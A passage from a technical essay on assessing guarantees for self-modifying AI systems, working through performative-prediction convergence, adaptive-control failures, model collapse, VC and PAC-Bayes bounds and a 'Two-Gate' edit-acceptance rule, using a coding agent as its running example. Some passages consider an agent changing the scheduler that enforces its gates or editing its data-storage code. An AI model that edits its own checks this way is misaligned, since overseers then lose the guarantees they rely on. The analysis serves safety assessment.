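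The scale also conflicts with the theorem's conclusion. It measures capability by how far the average logarithm of the ratio of the system's loss to an irreducible minimum has fallen since the reference date. If the geometric mean of that ratio was 8 at the reference date, capability can rise by at most $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. It cannot become infinite unless the assumed minimum is wrong, so no system can keep meeting the growth premise on this scale. Jafari and colleagues also count an infinite growth rate at a finite level as a singularity. The ceiling does not rule out that kind of singularity, or runaway AI progress in some other sense.

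### Retraining that changes its own data

The premise that the coding agent's data do not depend on the agent is false, but it can be replaced with a weaker one that an evaluator can partly measure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data on which developers later retrain them. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A coding agent similarly changes its own data if developers send it more of the bugs it handles well.

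Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears after a model with parameters $\theta$ goes into use. Its sensitivity is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which, for all pairs of models,

$$W_1(\mathcal D(\theta), \mathcal D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The two premises about the loss are that it curves upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$ (strong convexity) and that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit change in the parameters or the data (joint smoothness).

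The proof is a contraction argument. If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves by at least $\gamma$, its minimum then moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Retraining to the exact minimum each time therefore gives, in the form used by the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026),

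$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

Here $\theta_{PS}$ is the performatively stable point, a model that best fits the data it brings about. Retraining converges to it if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the condition is $\varepsilon < 0.25$. At a sensitivity of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the distance to $\theta_{PS}$ shrinks to at most 0.8 of its previous value each round, and to at most about 11 per cent of its initial value after ten rounds.

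At a sensitivity of 0.3, the theorem gives no information about whether retraining converges. The loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 4z)^2$ has $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 4$. If the mean of the data $z$ is $0.3\theta$, each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about six times as large. If the mean follows the same rule but cannot rise above 0.3, the sensitivity is still 0.3, but a model that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86, 1.04 and 1.2, and stays at 1.2. Both examples have the same three constants, but only the second converges. They are variations on a simulation in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and the limit is therefore 1.

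Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even when sensitivity is low. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome $y$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ is slightly positive, so is $y$, and retraining sets $\theta$ to −1. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next retraining sets $\theta$ to +1, and $\theta$ keeps alternating between the two values however small the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is. The loss of a large neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover an agent that retrains all of them. It can cover one that fits only a small final layer with a suitable penalty on large weights.

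In an experiment by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining converged even where the theorem did not guarantee it. They simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who respond by changing three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. With the penalty they used, $\gamma$ was about 0.054 and $\beta$ at least 2, so the theorem required a sensitivity below about 0.027. Only one of the sensitivities they tested, 0.01, met this condition. They also tested a variant that takes a single gradient step per round. None of the sensitivities met the stricter theoretical limit for this variant, but it still converged when the sensitivity was small and diverged when it was large. The applicants' responses followed a formula, so the experiment gives little evidence of how sensitive real borrowers are.

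These limits also assume that every round of retraining uses the full distribution. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to a small neighbourhood of the stable point, but only if $\varepsilon < \gamma/2\beta$. In the worked example this lowers the limit to 0.125, so the theorem does not cover a sensitivity of 0.2. The required sample size also grows as $(1/\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the radius of the neighbourhood and $m$ is the number of dimensions of the data. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and ten dimensions, this is $10^{20}$, ignoring constant factors.

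To estimate the sensitivity, an evaluator can run two versions at the same time on randomly assigned projects and record the data that results from each. Suppose the versions' parameters are 0.5 apart and the earth mover's distance between the two datasets is 0.08. The ratio of data distance to parameter distance is then 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Two finite samples differ even if they come from the same distribution, so the evaluator should also give one version to both groups. If that comparison yields a distance of 0.02, noise could account for about 0.04 of the ratio.

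The sensitivity is the largest ratio over all pairs of models, so one clear result above 0.25 refutes the premise, while ten results near 0.16 only support it. The support is stronger if the tests include pairs that lie far apart and pairs near the current version. The evaluator must also measure $\beta$ in the same units as the data.

Two further premises are easy to overlook. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when it runs, but developers who remember last month's failures may treat an identical agent differently. The definition also requires a distance between versions, and there is no obvious way to measure one between two search tools. Sengupta's design freezes the language model and changes only a small adapter and the surrounding software. Sengupta counts any edit to that software as one unit of distance and estimates its effect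 from rewards.

The premise about sensitivity is less strict if some of the data do not react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share $\alpha$ of the data does not react, the limit on sensitivity rises to $\gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$. With half the data unresponsive, the limit in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and at a sensitivity of 0.3 the distance shrinks to 0.6 of its value each round. However, the unresponsive data may change for outside reasons, in which case the stable point moves and retraining follows it instead of converging.

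Retraining can also converge to a stable point that isn't the best model available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. When the original bias and the effect of the forecast are both set to 0.2, retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, with an expected loss of 0.188. The lowest expected loss is 0.183, at $\theta = 0.33$. The difference in loss is small here, and they prove an upper bound on the distance between the two points. The bound grows with the sensitivity.

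### Stability proofs and unmodelled dynamics

In one well-documented case, from adaptive control, the false premise concerned the structure of the system. An adaptive controller steers a machine, called the plant, and adjusts its own gains while it runs. These gains are numbers that determine how strongly it responds to measurements and commands. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers were globally stable and that, from any starting point, the plant's output would come to follow a reference model of the desired response.

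In a simple case, the proof takes a few lines. Let $e$ be the difference between the plant's output and the reference model, $\tilde k$ the difference between the present gains and the ideal ones, and $w$ the signals that the gains multiply. For a plant with a single lag,

$$\dot e = -3e + 2\tilde k \cdot w, \qquad \dot{\tilde k} = -w\,e, \qquad V = e^2 + 2\|\tilde k\|^2, \qquad \dot V = -6e^2.$$

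A dot over a letter means its rate of change. $V$ never rises because the two terms containing $\tilde k \cdot w$ cancel. They cancel only if the error responds to a change in the gains without further delay.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all these proofs require the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between the control signal and the output. No designer knows this for a physical machine, which always has some fast behaviour that the model omits. The proofs also left out disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues simulated the plant

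$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u,$$

where $u$ is the control signal, $y$ is the output and $s$ stands for the rate of change. The controller's design assumed only the first fraction. The second describes a well-damped lag that dies away about fifteen times faster and leaves slow signals almost unchanged. The results depended on the command and on the disturbance added to the output.

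| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output settles for a long time with an error, then becomes unstable |

Two mechanisms explain the failures. At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant lags by 180 degrees, so each correction arrives after the error has changed sign and makes the error larger. At other frequencies, the gains drift because the update multiplies the error by the signals $w$. If both contain the same oscillation, the product contains $\sin^2$, which averages one half, so the gains keep growing even though the output looks steady.

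This drift would be harmless for the plant in the designer's model, since a single lag stays stable under any amount of feedback of the right sign. But a standard stability calculation shows that the full plant becomes unstable if a constant feedback gain exceeds about 17. In the simulations, the gain started at 0.65.

Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so a disturbance one fifth as strong takes 25 times as long to cause instability. In a short test, the controller would have appeared to work well. In another simulation, the fast dynamics were less damped, with $100/(s^2+8s+100)$ as the second fraction, which lowers the gain limit to about 4.4 by the same calculation. A disturbance of $0.1\sin 8t$ then led to instability in about the same time as $0.5\sin 8t$ had before.

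The counterexamples needed checking too. Two colleagues found errors in earlier simulations by Rohrs et al., who corrected them for the 1983 report. Rohrs et al. proved that parts of the adaptation mechanism can amplify signals without limit, but they call their argument that this causes instability "somewhat heuristic" and rely on the simulations to support it.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that, without a remedy, the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. In the 1985 journal version, which has the same title, they accepted the algorithms' use where engineers can ensure stability in another way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable. The later conclusion is more defensible because the simulations refute a general guarantee but do not show that every adaptive controller fails.

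Some proposed repairs did not work. According to Rohrs and colleagues, filtering fast oscillations out of the error only moves the dangerous frequency lower. Commands that vary enough to keep the controller learning can give the ideal system a stability margin, but that margin may be extremely small, and the commands must vary mostly at low frequencies. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring the signals and, when they carry too little information, either adding small perturbations or switching the adaptation off.

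Later work changed the theorems as well as the controllers. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists modifications to counter the instabilities, followed by proofs that signals stay bounded under bounded disturbances, which is a weaker guarantee than an error that goes to zero. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection, which stops a gain from crossing a preset boundary, and proved robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose internal state the controller can measure. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017) gives further sufficient conditions for boundedness. To rely on projection, an engineer has to know where to put the boundary. In the example above, a limit of 10 on the feedback gain would be safe for the first plant but too high for the second.

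Adaptive control was in use long before these proofs existed. One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, and it crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrumentation failures, which also affected the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in the interface design. It describes the control system's behaviour as anomalous, so adaptation was part of the accident but does not explain it alone. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduces the conditions in a detailed simulation and proposes a "provably correct" redesign. None of the later stability theorems covered the original controller, so the accident is not a counterexample to them. The redesign does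 have a proof, but an assessor would still have to compare its premises with a real aircraft.

### Replacing old data or keeping them

Retraining on old data can determine whether a system that learns from its own output converges. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone.

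This can happen in a variant of the example with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, where the data move against the model and have a mean of $-0.3\theta$. Retraining on only the latest data multiplies $\theta$ by −1.2 each round, so it swings from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73. If each round instead pools the two latest datasets, $\theta$ goes from 1 to −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46 and −0.11, and the swings shrink toward zero. Pooling doesn't help if the data move in the same direction as the model, because there are no swings to average out.

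The choice between replacing and keeping data also explains why two results from 2024 about generative models that train on their own output appear to conflict. Sengupta summarises both. Shumailov and co-workers reported that such models collapse when new data replace the old: rare cases disappear from their output and its variance shrinks. Gerstgrasser and co-workers found that when new data accumulate alongside the old, the error stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds.

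A simple system might fit a normal distribution to 100 real measurements, draw 100 new values from it, fit a new distribution, and repeat. If each fit uses only the newest 100 values, its expected variance is 99 per cent of the previous fit's. On average, about 37 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1 per cent after 500. If each fit uses all the values so far, including the real ones, the expected fraction of variance lost in round $t$ is $1/(100(t+1)^2)$. These losses add up to less than 0.7 per cent, no matter how many rounds there are. A language model is far more complicated, but the calculation shows that changing the data rule alone can reverse the conclusion.

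A result from 2025 covers cases in between. As Sengupta reports it, Fu and co-workers proved that with a constant share $\alpha$ of real data, the cumulative shift after $t$ rounds stays below a limit proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}.$$

With 10 per cent real data, this factor is about 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. With 1 per cent, it can approach 100. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the factor approaches $t$, so the bound grows with every round. A bound that grows without limit cannot rule out collapse, though it does not prove that collapse will happen.

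For the coding agent that trains on its own successful repairs, the assessor should therefore read the code that stores the training data. A team may say that its data accumulate while a storage quota deletes all but the latest 10,000 repairs. If the agent can edit the storage code, a one-line change could also turn accumulation into replacement. The collapse result may not apply either, because the tests that decide which repairs count as successful add information from outside the model, which pure self-training lacks.

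## Putting numbers into a performance bound

A bound can have a correct proof, and the running system can meet all its premises, but the bound may still exclude nothing. The assessor finds this out by inserting numbers:

1. Write out the bound with every constant, including those that the notation hides.
2. Insert a value from the running system for each symbol, and record where the value came from.
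3. Compare the result with the largest value the quantity can take, with what guessing would achieve, and with the incumbent's measured loss.

The first step, finding the constants, often takes longest because authors often write bounds with $O$ or $\tilde O$, which leave out constant factors. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between measured and expected loss by $c\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$, where $K$ is the capacity of a family of predictors, $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ is a "universal constant" with no stated value. With $K = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 0.011 if $c$ is 1. A standard bound with all its constants gives 0.095 for the same values.

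A constant can also conceal something that grows. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that changes its own step sizes during training, and they limit the average gap between expected and measured loss by the sum $M$ of all the steps. In an earlier version of their paper the limit was $CM/m$ for $m$ training examples, with $C$ a fixed constant. The proof had divided one term by $m$ that should have stayed undivided. The revised limit is

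$$\frac{2LG}{m}\,M e^{\beta M},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, $G$ limits the size of the gradient and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes. Let all three be 1, with 500 examples and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, so that $M = 10$. The earlier formula gives 0.11 and the revised one gives 881, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The revised bound is already vacuous after about 410 such steps. It also requires that the step sizes do not depend on the training examples, which rules out an agent that slows its training after looking at the results.

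If neither the paper nor its proof gives a value for a constant, the assessor can substitute a textbook result or write "unknown".

### Capacity and uniform convergence

Suppose the coding agent has a filter that predicts whether a repair will break another feature, and the agent keeps editing that filter. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected loss of a filter that someone fixed before looking at the test data. But an agent that tries many filters and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss is partly selecting for luck, so it needs a bound that holds for all the filters at once. This is called uniform convergence.

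The possible gap between measured and expected loss depends on how many ways the family can label examples. A family shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For points on a line, the rule "positive if $x \ge k$" can give a single point either label, depending on $k$. With two points, it cannot make the left one positive and the right one negative, so its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in a plane can separate the corners of a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

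The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for the VC dimension. The rules that take the sign of $\sin(ax)$ have only one parameter, $a$, but they shatter sets of every size, so their VC dimension is infinite.

A family with VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ points in at most $(en/d)^d$ different ways, if $n$ is at least $d$. For $d = 10$ and 200,000 points, this is about $10^{47}$ of the roughly $10^{60{,}206}$ possible labellings. The university lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* use such a count to derive a bound in three steps. First, they replace the unknown expected loss with the measured loss on an imagined second sample of the same size, which introduces a factor of 2. Next, they count filters that give identical labels to all $2m$ points in the two samples as one case, so even an infinite family reduces to a finite number $N$ of cases. Finally,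 they use a Hoeffding-type inequality to limit the chance that the losses on the two samples differ by $\epsilon/2$ to $2e^{-\epsilon^2 m/8}$ in each case, and the union bound to add these chances over all $N$ cases.

Setting the total, $4Ne^{-\epsilon^2 m/8}$, equal to $\delta$ and inserting the limit on $N$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every member $h$ of the family,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

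A linear rule that uses nine measurements of a repair, such as the number of changed lines, has VC dimension 10. With 999 measurements it has VC dimension 1,000, and with 9,999 it has 10,000. For 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives these values:

| VC dimension | Gap | Limit on expected loss if measured loss is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

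The last row is vacuous. The middle row rules out an expected loss above 0.81, but a coin toss already achieves 0.50. At VC dimension 10,000, lowering the bound's gap to 0.10 takes about 86 million examples.

Sharper bounds exist, with smaller constants and without the logarithm. But theorists have proved that any guarantee that covers every source of data needs at least $d/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to a constant factor, for a gap of $\epsilon$.

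Testing the filter now in use takes much less data. With 10,000 fresh cases and one fixed version, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 at the same $\delta$, which is about an eighth of the gap in the table's first row, with a tenth of the data. The margin is the same for a linear rule and a network with a billion weights because the formula does not include the VC dimension.

The advantage of the uniform bound is that it covers filters nobody has built yet. The agent can study all 100,000 examples, design its five-hundredth filter around them, and still rely on the bound, provided that the new filter belongs to the family and the i.i.d. assumption holds.

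### The reachable family

For a self-modifying system, it is difficult to decide which family of predictors the bound should cover. The initial family is too small if the agent can extend it, and the set of all conceivable predictors has infinite capacity. Wang and colleagues choose the reachable family, which is the union of every class the agent can move to, and work out how each of their five axes affects it.

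| Axis | Example in the coding agent | Effect on the reachable family |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A new optimiser for training the filter | None, if the filter can still express the same rules |
| Representation | More measurements of each repair | Enlarges it |
| Architecture | Extra layers, or new routes between tools | Enlarges it if the new structure can express more |
| Substrate | A machine with a different memory | Changes it only through what the machine can compute or store |
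| Scheduler | A stricter rule about which edits to consider | Mostly removes paths, so it can shrink the family |

The substrate can affect what is learnable even for a very simple family of rules. The family "positive if $x \ge k$" on the whole numbers has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn on an ordinary computer. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot learn every rule in the family, because there are more possible values of $k$ than states to represent them.

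The main theorem is that learnability survives if and only if the union has a finite VC dimension. One direction of the proof applies uniform convergence to the union. If its VC dimension is at most $K$, enough data will bring the measured loss of every filter the agent can reach as close as one likes to its expected loss. The other direction uses a worst case. Suppose the union shatters a set of 1,000 points, the data come only from those points with equal probability, and a coin toss decides each point's label. After 500 examples the learner has seen about 39 per cent of the points and can only guess at the rest, so its expected loss is about 0.30. If the union shatters sets of every size, the same construction shows that no sample size is large enough to guarantee a low loss.

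The revised paper limits the capacity of the union of the classes, whereas the earlier version limited only the capacity of each class along the way. The union can have a much larger capacity than any single class. For example, if every version of an agent contains exactly one hard-coded filter, each version has capacity 0, since a single filter cannot label anything in two ways, but the agent might be able to reach every filter that a program can express. An assessor who receives a capacity figure for each version should therefore ask for the capacity of all the versions together.

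In the paper's polynomial example, the union is easy to handle because polynomials of a higher degree include those of a lower degree. Polynomials of degree $k$ on a line have VC dimension $k+1$. To keep the gap below 0.25 with 100,000 examples, an agent can raise the degree to at most 88.

This calculation is harder for neural networks. Wang and colleagues suggest a computable upper limit of $cW\log W$ for a common type of network with $W$ weights. With $c = 1$ and the natural logarithm, the limit for a network with one million weights is about 14 million. The textbook bound would then require more than 100 billion examples for a gap of 0.10. The revised version of their paper adds that having such a limit for each architecture does not automatically limit the union of several.

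Wang and colleagues fairly describe their theorem as classical theory applied to a new object. Statisticians have long known that a fixed family is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The theorem is useful to an assessor mainly because it identifies the object whose capacity a developer would have to control.

The paper's more alarming claim, that an agent can rationally modify itself until it no longer meets the conditions for learning, has a narrower basis, because the proof gives the agent a utility that includes a bonus for capacity itself. Such an agent will keep enlarging its family. The result shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely for an agent rewarded only for correct predictions.

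### The Two-Gate rule

To keep an agent on the safe side of the theorem, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two conditions. (Cai and others use the name "Two-Gate" for a different rule.) The capacity gate admits a candidate only if it comes from a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most $K(m)$, a limit that depends on the number of training examples. The validation gate requires the measured loss on independent validation data to fall by more than twice the possible error:

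$$\hat R_V(h_{new}) \le \hat R_V(h_{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau).$$

Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the uniform gap for the capped family on the validation data, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. The candidate's expected loss is at most $\varepsilon_V$ above its measured loss, and the incumbent's expected loss is at most $\varepsilon_V$ below its measured loss, so a measured drop of $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$ guarantees a true drop of at least $\tau$. With high probability this holds for every accepted edit at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation data for all of them. Requiring a minimum drop also limits the number of accepted edits. If the expected loss starts at 0.30, cannot go below 0.10 and falls by at least 0.01 with each edit, the agent accepts at most 20 edits.

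The paper does not specify the constant in $\varepsilon_V$, so an assessor has to supply one. With the textbook bound, 100,000 validation examples and a capacity limit of 10, $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.095 and the measured loss has to fall by at least 0.19. An incumbent with a measured loss of 0.15 could then never be replaced, because even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.15. The earlier version recommends a capacity limit proportional to $\sqrt m$. With a factor of 1 and 100,000 examples each for training and validation, the limit is 316 and the required drop is 0.87, which hardly any candidate could achieve.

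To accept a measured gain of 0.04 with $\tau = 0$ and a capacity limit of 10, the rule based on the uniform bound needs about 2.9 million validation examples, but it can reuse them for every candidate. A direct comparison of two fixed filters on the same fresh examples needs about 3,700 at an error chance of 5 per cent, but each new candidate needs a new set. If the error budget for the whole series is 5 per cent, the fresh sets together exceed 2.9 million examples after about 270 candidates. The uniform bound could therefore need less data for a very long series, though it needs far more for a short one.

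The rule protects the agent only while the gates stay in force. In the revised version, Wang and colleagues explicitly require either that the agent cannot change the scheduler that applies the gates or that every permitted change preserves the same capped family. They also narrowed the guarantee for the final filter, which is now compared only with the best filter in the class the agent has actually reached. The earlier version compared it with the best filter in the whole capped family. That guarantee could fail because a cautious gate might accept no changes and leave the agent with a straight-line filter even though an excellent curved one exists within the cap.

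### Two simulations that the revision dropped

The version that Wang and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 contains no experiments. The earlier version had two small simulations. In one, an agent could raise the degree of a polynomial to at most 30, with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and deliberately noisy labels. The test loss ended at 0.350 under the Two-Gate rule, compared with 0.409 for an agent that accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise its training loss. In the other, the family stayed fixed, and the gap between test and training loss was smaller when training stopped at a preset sum of steps.

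The settings of the polynomial simulation are worth checking in the same way as a bound. Wang and colleagues set the constant in the validation gate to 0.10, which makes $\varepsilon_V$ about 0.075 with 60 examples and a capacity limit of 31. Even for a single fixed filter with an expected loss of 0.35, the measured loss on 60 examples is off by more than that about a fifth of the time, while the stated error chance was 5 per cent. A constant of 1 would have required a drop in loss of 1.5, so the gate would have rejected everything. The simulation therefore used a sensible heuristic that lacks the theorem's guarantee.

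The capacity limit may have had no effect. Polynomials of degree 30 on a line have VC dimension 31, so if the simulation counted capacity this way, the limit never rejected a candidate and the validation gate produced the whole difference. In that case, the simulation is evidence only that checking edits on separate data helps, which few people would dispute.

### What exceeding the cap predicts

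A distribution-free guarantee covers even the worst possible source of data, such as one that labels points by coin toss. Real bug reports don't come from such a source. An agent that exceeds the capacity limit loses this worst-case guarantee, but its next filter may still do well on the reports it receives.

Large neural networks are the best-known example. In 2017, Zhang and co-workers trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the correct labels. Rademacher complexity, which the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* uses to derive bounds, essentially measures how well a family can match random labels on the sample. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the resulting bound is vacuous even though the true error is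 low.

Counting only the networks that training actually finds does not always improve the bound, and the same limit applies to the reachable family, which counts only the predictors that an agent actually reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that there are learning problems in which the trained predictor has a low error, but every bound based on uniform convergence is nearly vacuous, even for the smallest set of predictors that training is likely to produce. A developer could therefore determine the reachable family exactly and still get no useful number.

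In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues answered that a single oversized model may generalise well, but an agent that enlarges itself over hundreds of edits accumulates risk. This is plausible, since every selection on the same evidence is another chance to overfit. They supported it with the simulation that used 60 validation examples. They also wrote that high-stakes developers who do without capacity control have "no basis for trust". This does not follow, because a test on fresh data gives a guarantee for the version tested, whatever the capacity of the family it came from.

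The revised paper's scope statement avoids most of these objections. It makes the main guarantees conditional on the theorem's assumptions, and for realistic agents it claims only that a stronger theory must either preserve capacity control or replace it. An assessor should hold both the paper and any developer who cites it to that statement.

### Non-vacuous bounds for large models

The most successful replacement so far gives up treating all predictors alike. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each predictor $h$ in a countable family a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The union bound then grants each one a share $P(h)$ of the permitted error, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

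$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is small for predictors that the analyst considered likely in advance. The bound holds whatever weights the analyst chooses, but a poor choice can make it loose. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to predictors that draw their parameters at random.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy used such a bound in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous result for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. Their bound covers a network with random weights, not the ordinary network an engineer would use. Other researchers have since extended such results to language models by compressing them, because a model with a short description can have a large weight $P(h)$. If a model has one billion weights at 2 bits each, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is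 about 1.4 billion. The margin is about 0.03 with a trillion independent examples and 2.6 with 100 million.

A bound for Llama 2 covers a version with 2 bits per weight, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* points out that the bound need not hold for the original model. For a self-modifying system, the assessor has to check that the version the bound covers is the one that goes into use.

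A "non-vacuous" bound can still guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active entries in a dictionary of features instead of the number of weights, and states the loss in bits per predicted word or word fragment. A uniform guess over the vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a loss of 15.62 bits.

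| Model | Uniform guess | Measured loss | Bound, 32,000 calibration examples | Bound, 200,000 calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 6.43–6.44 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

Bits are easier to judge when converted to the number of equally likely options they represent. For GPT-2 Small, guessing corresponds to about 50,000 options and the measured loss to about 165. The better bound guarantees only about 29,000, which beats guessing, as the definition requires, but would not help anyone choose between two versions of an agent. The result for Gemma-2B is stronger, with about 12,000 options guaranteed out of 256,000. The larger model also needed fewer examples to get below the guessing baseline, about 28,000 compared with 55,000.

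Researchers have also studied the kinds of change that coding agents make. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program checks the model's answers, as a test suite checks repairs. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers systems that optimise the prompt but not the model. It notes that a bound can be vacuous if the analyst treats all possible prompts alike, especially with few examples, because the number of prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length.

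In the running example, suppose the coding agent writes a new prompt of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. If all such prompts have equal weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 1,150, and the margin is 1.7 with 200 bug reports and 0.24 with 10,000. More informative weights can come from a language model that was fixed before the reports arrived. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the fragments is one eighth, $\ln(1/P(h))$ falls to about 208, and the margins fall to 0.73 and 0.10.

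The weights may also depend on the incumbent, as long as the agent had it before the reports came in. Then only the edit needs a description, so the margin doesn't depend on the size of the underlying model. With 10,000 reports, the margin is 0.19 for an edit that takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.06 for one that takes 100 bits. Once the agent has used the reports to choose an edit and accepted it, it can't reuse them as new evidence when the next set of weights depends on that edit.

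## What tests can and cannot show about a system that changes itself

An assessor who has checked a proof and put numbers into its bound may still have an unverified premise or a bound that rules nothing out. The obvious next step is to run the system, and what this can show depends on what the assessor tests.

| Target | Example for the coding agent | What a test can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion for one version | Version 12 breaks another feature in fewer than 1 per cent of repairs | An estimate with a confidence limit |
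| A premise | The mix of bug reports stays the same | A refutation, or support that grows with each check |
| A constant | How far the data move when the agent changes | The largest value so far, which may be below the true one |
| The conclusion for all future versions | No later version ever deletes a test | No measurement, because those versions do not exist yet |

Test results for versions 1 to 12 are evidence about version 13 only if the process that produces the edits stays the same, and a self-modifying system can change that process. So without a proof that accepted edits preserve a property, every new version needs a new test.

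### Asking for a finite prediction

Suppose a theorem implies that the agent's failure rate converges to 0.10 as the number of edits grows, and the measured rate after 1,000 edits is 0.35. This measurement does not refute the theorem, because any finite series of results can be the start of a series that converges to 0.10. For the same reason, a measured rate of 0.11 would not confirm it. Similarly, a proof about a problem that repeats forever refuted the convergence theorem for Adam, which failed training runs alone could not have done.

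The assessor should therefore ask for a written rate of convergence before the run. The developer might derive from the proof that after $T$ edits the failure rate is within $2/\sqrt{T}$ of 0.10, with probability at least 95 per cent. After 400 edits, the rate should be at most 0.20. A measured rate of 0.30 on 1,000 fresh reports misses this bound by far more than the sampling error of about 0.03. One miss could still be among the permitted 5 per cent, so ten independent runs are better. If the claim is true, the probability that three or more of the ten miss is at most about 1.2 per cent.

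When a proof gives no rate, the developer can make a forecast from experience, such as "below 0.20 by edit 400". A failed forecast doesn't refute the theorem, but the developer evidently understands the system less well than the claim suggested. If the developer refuses to name any finite number, no customer's experience could ever contradict the guarantee.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Safety claims often concern events that should almost never happen, such as the agent deleting a customer's database. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

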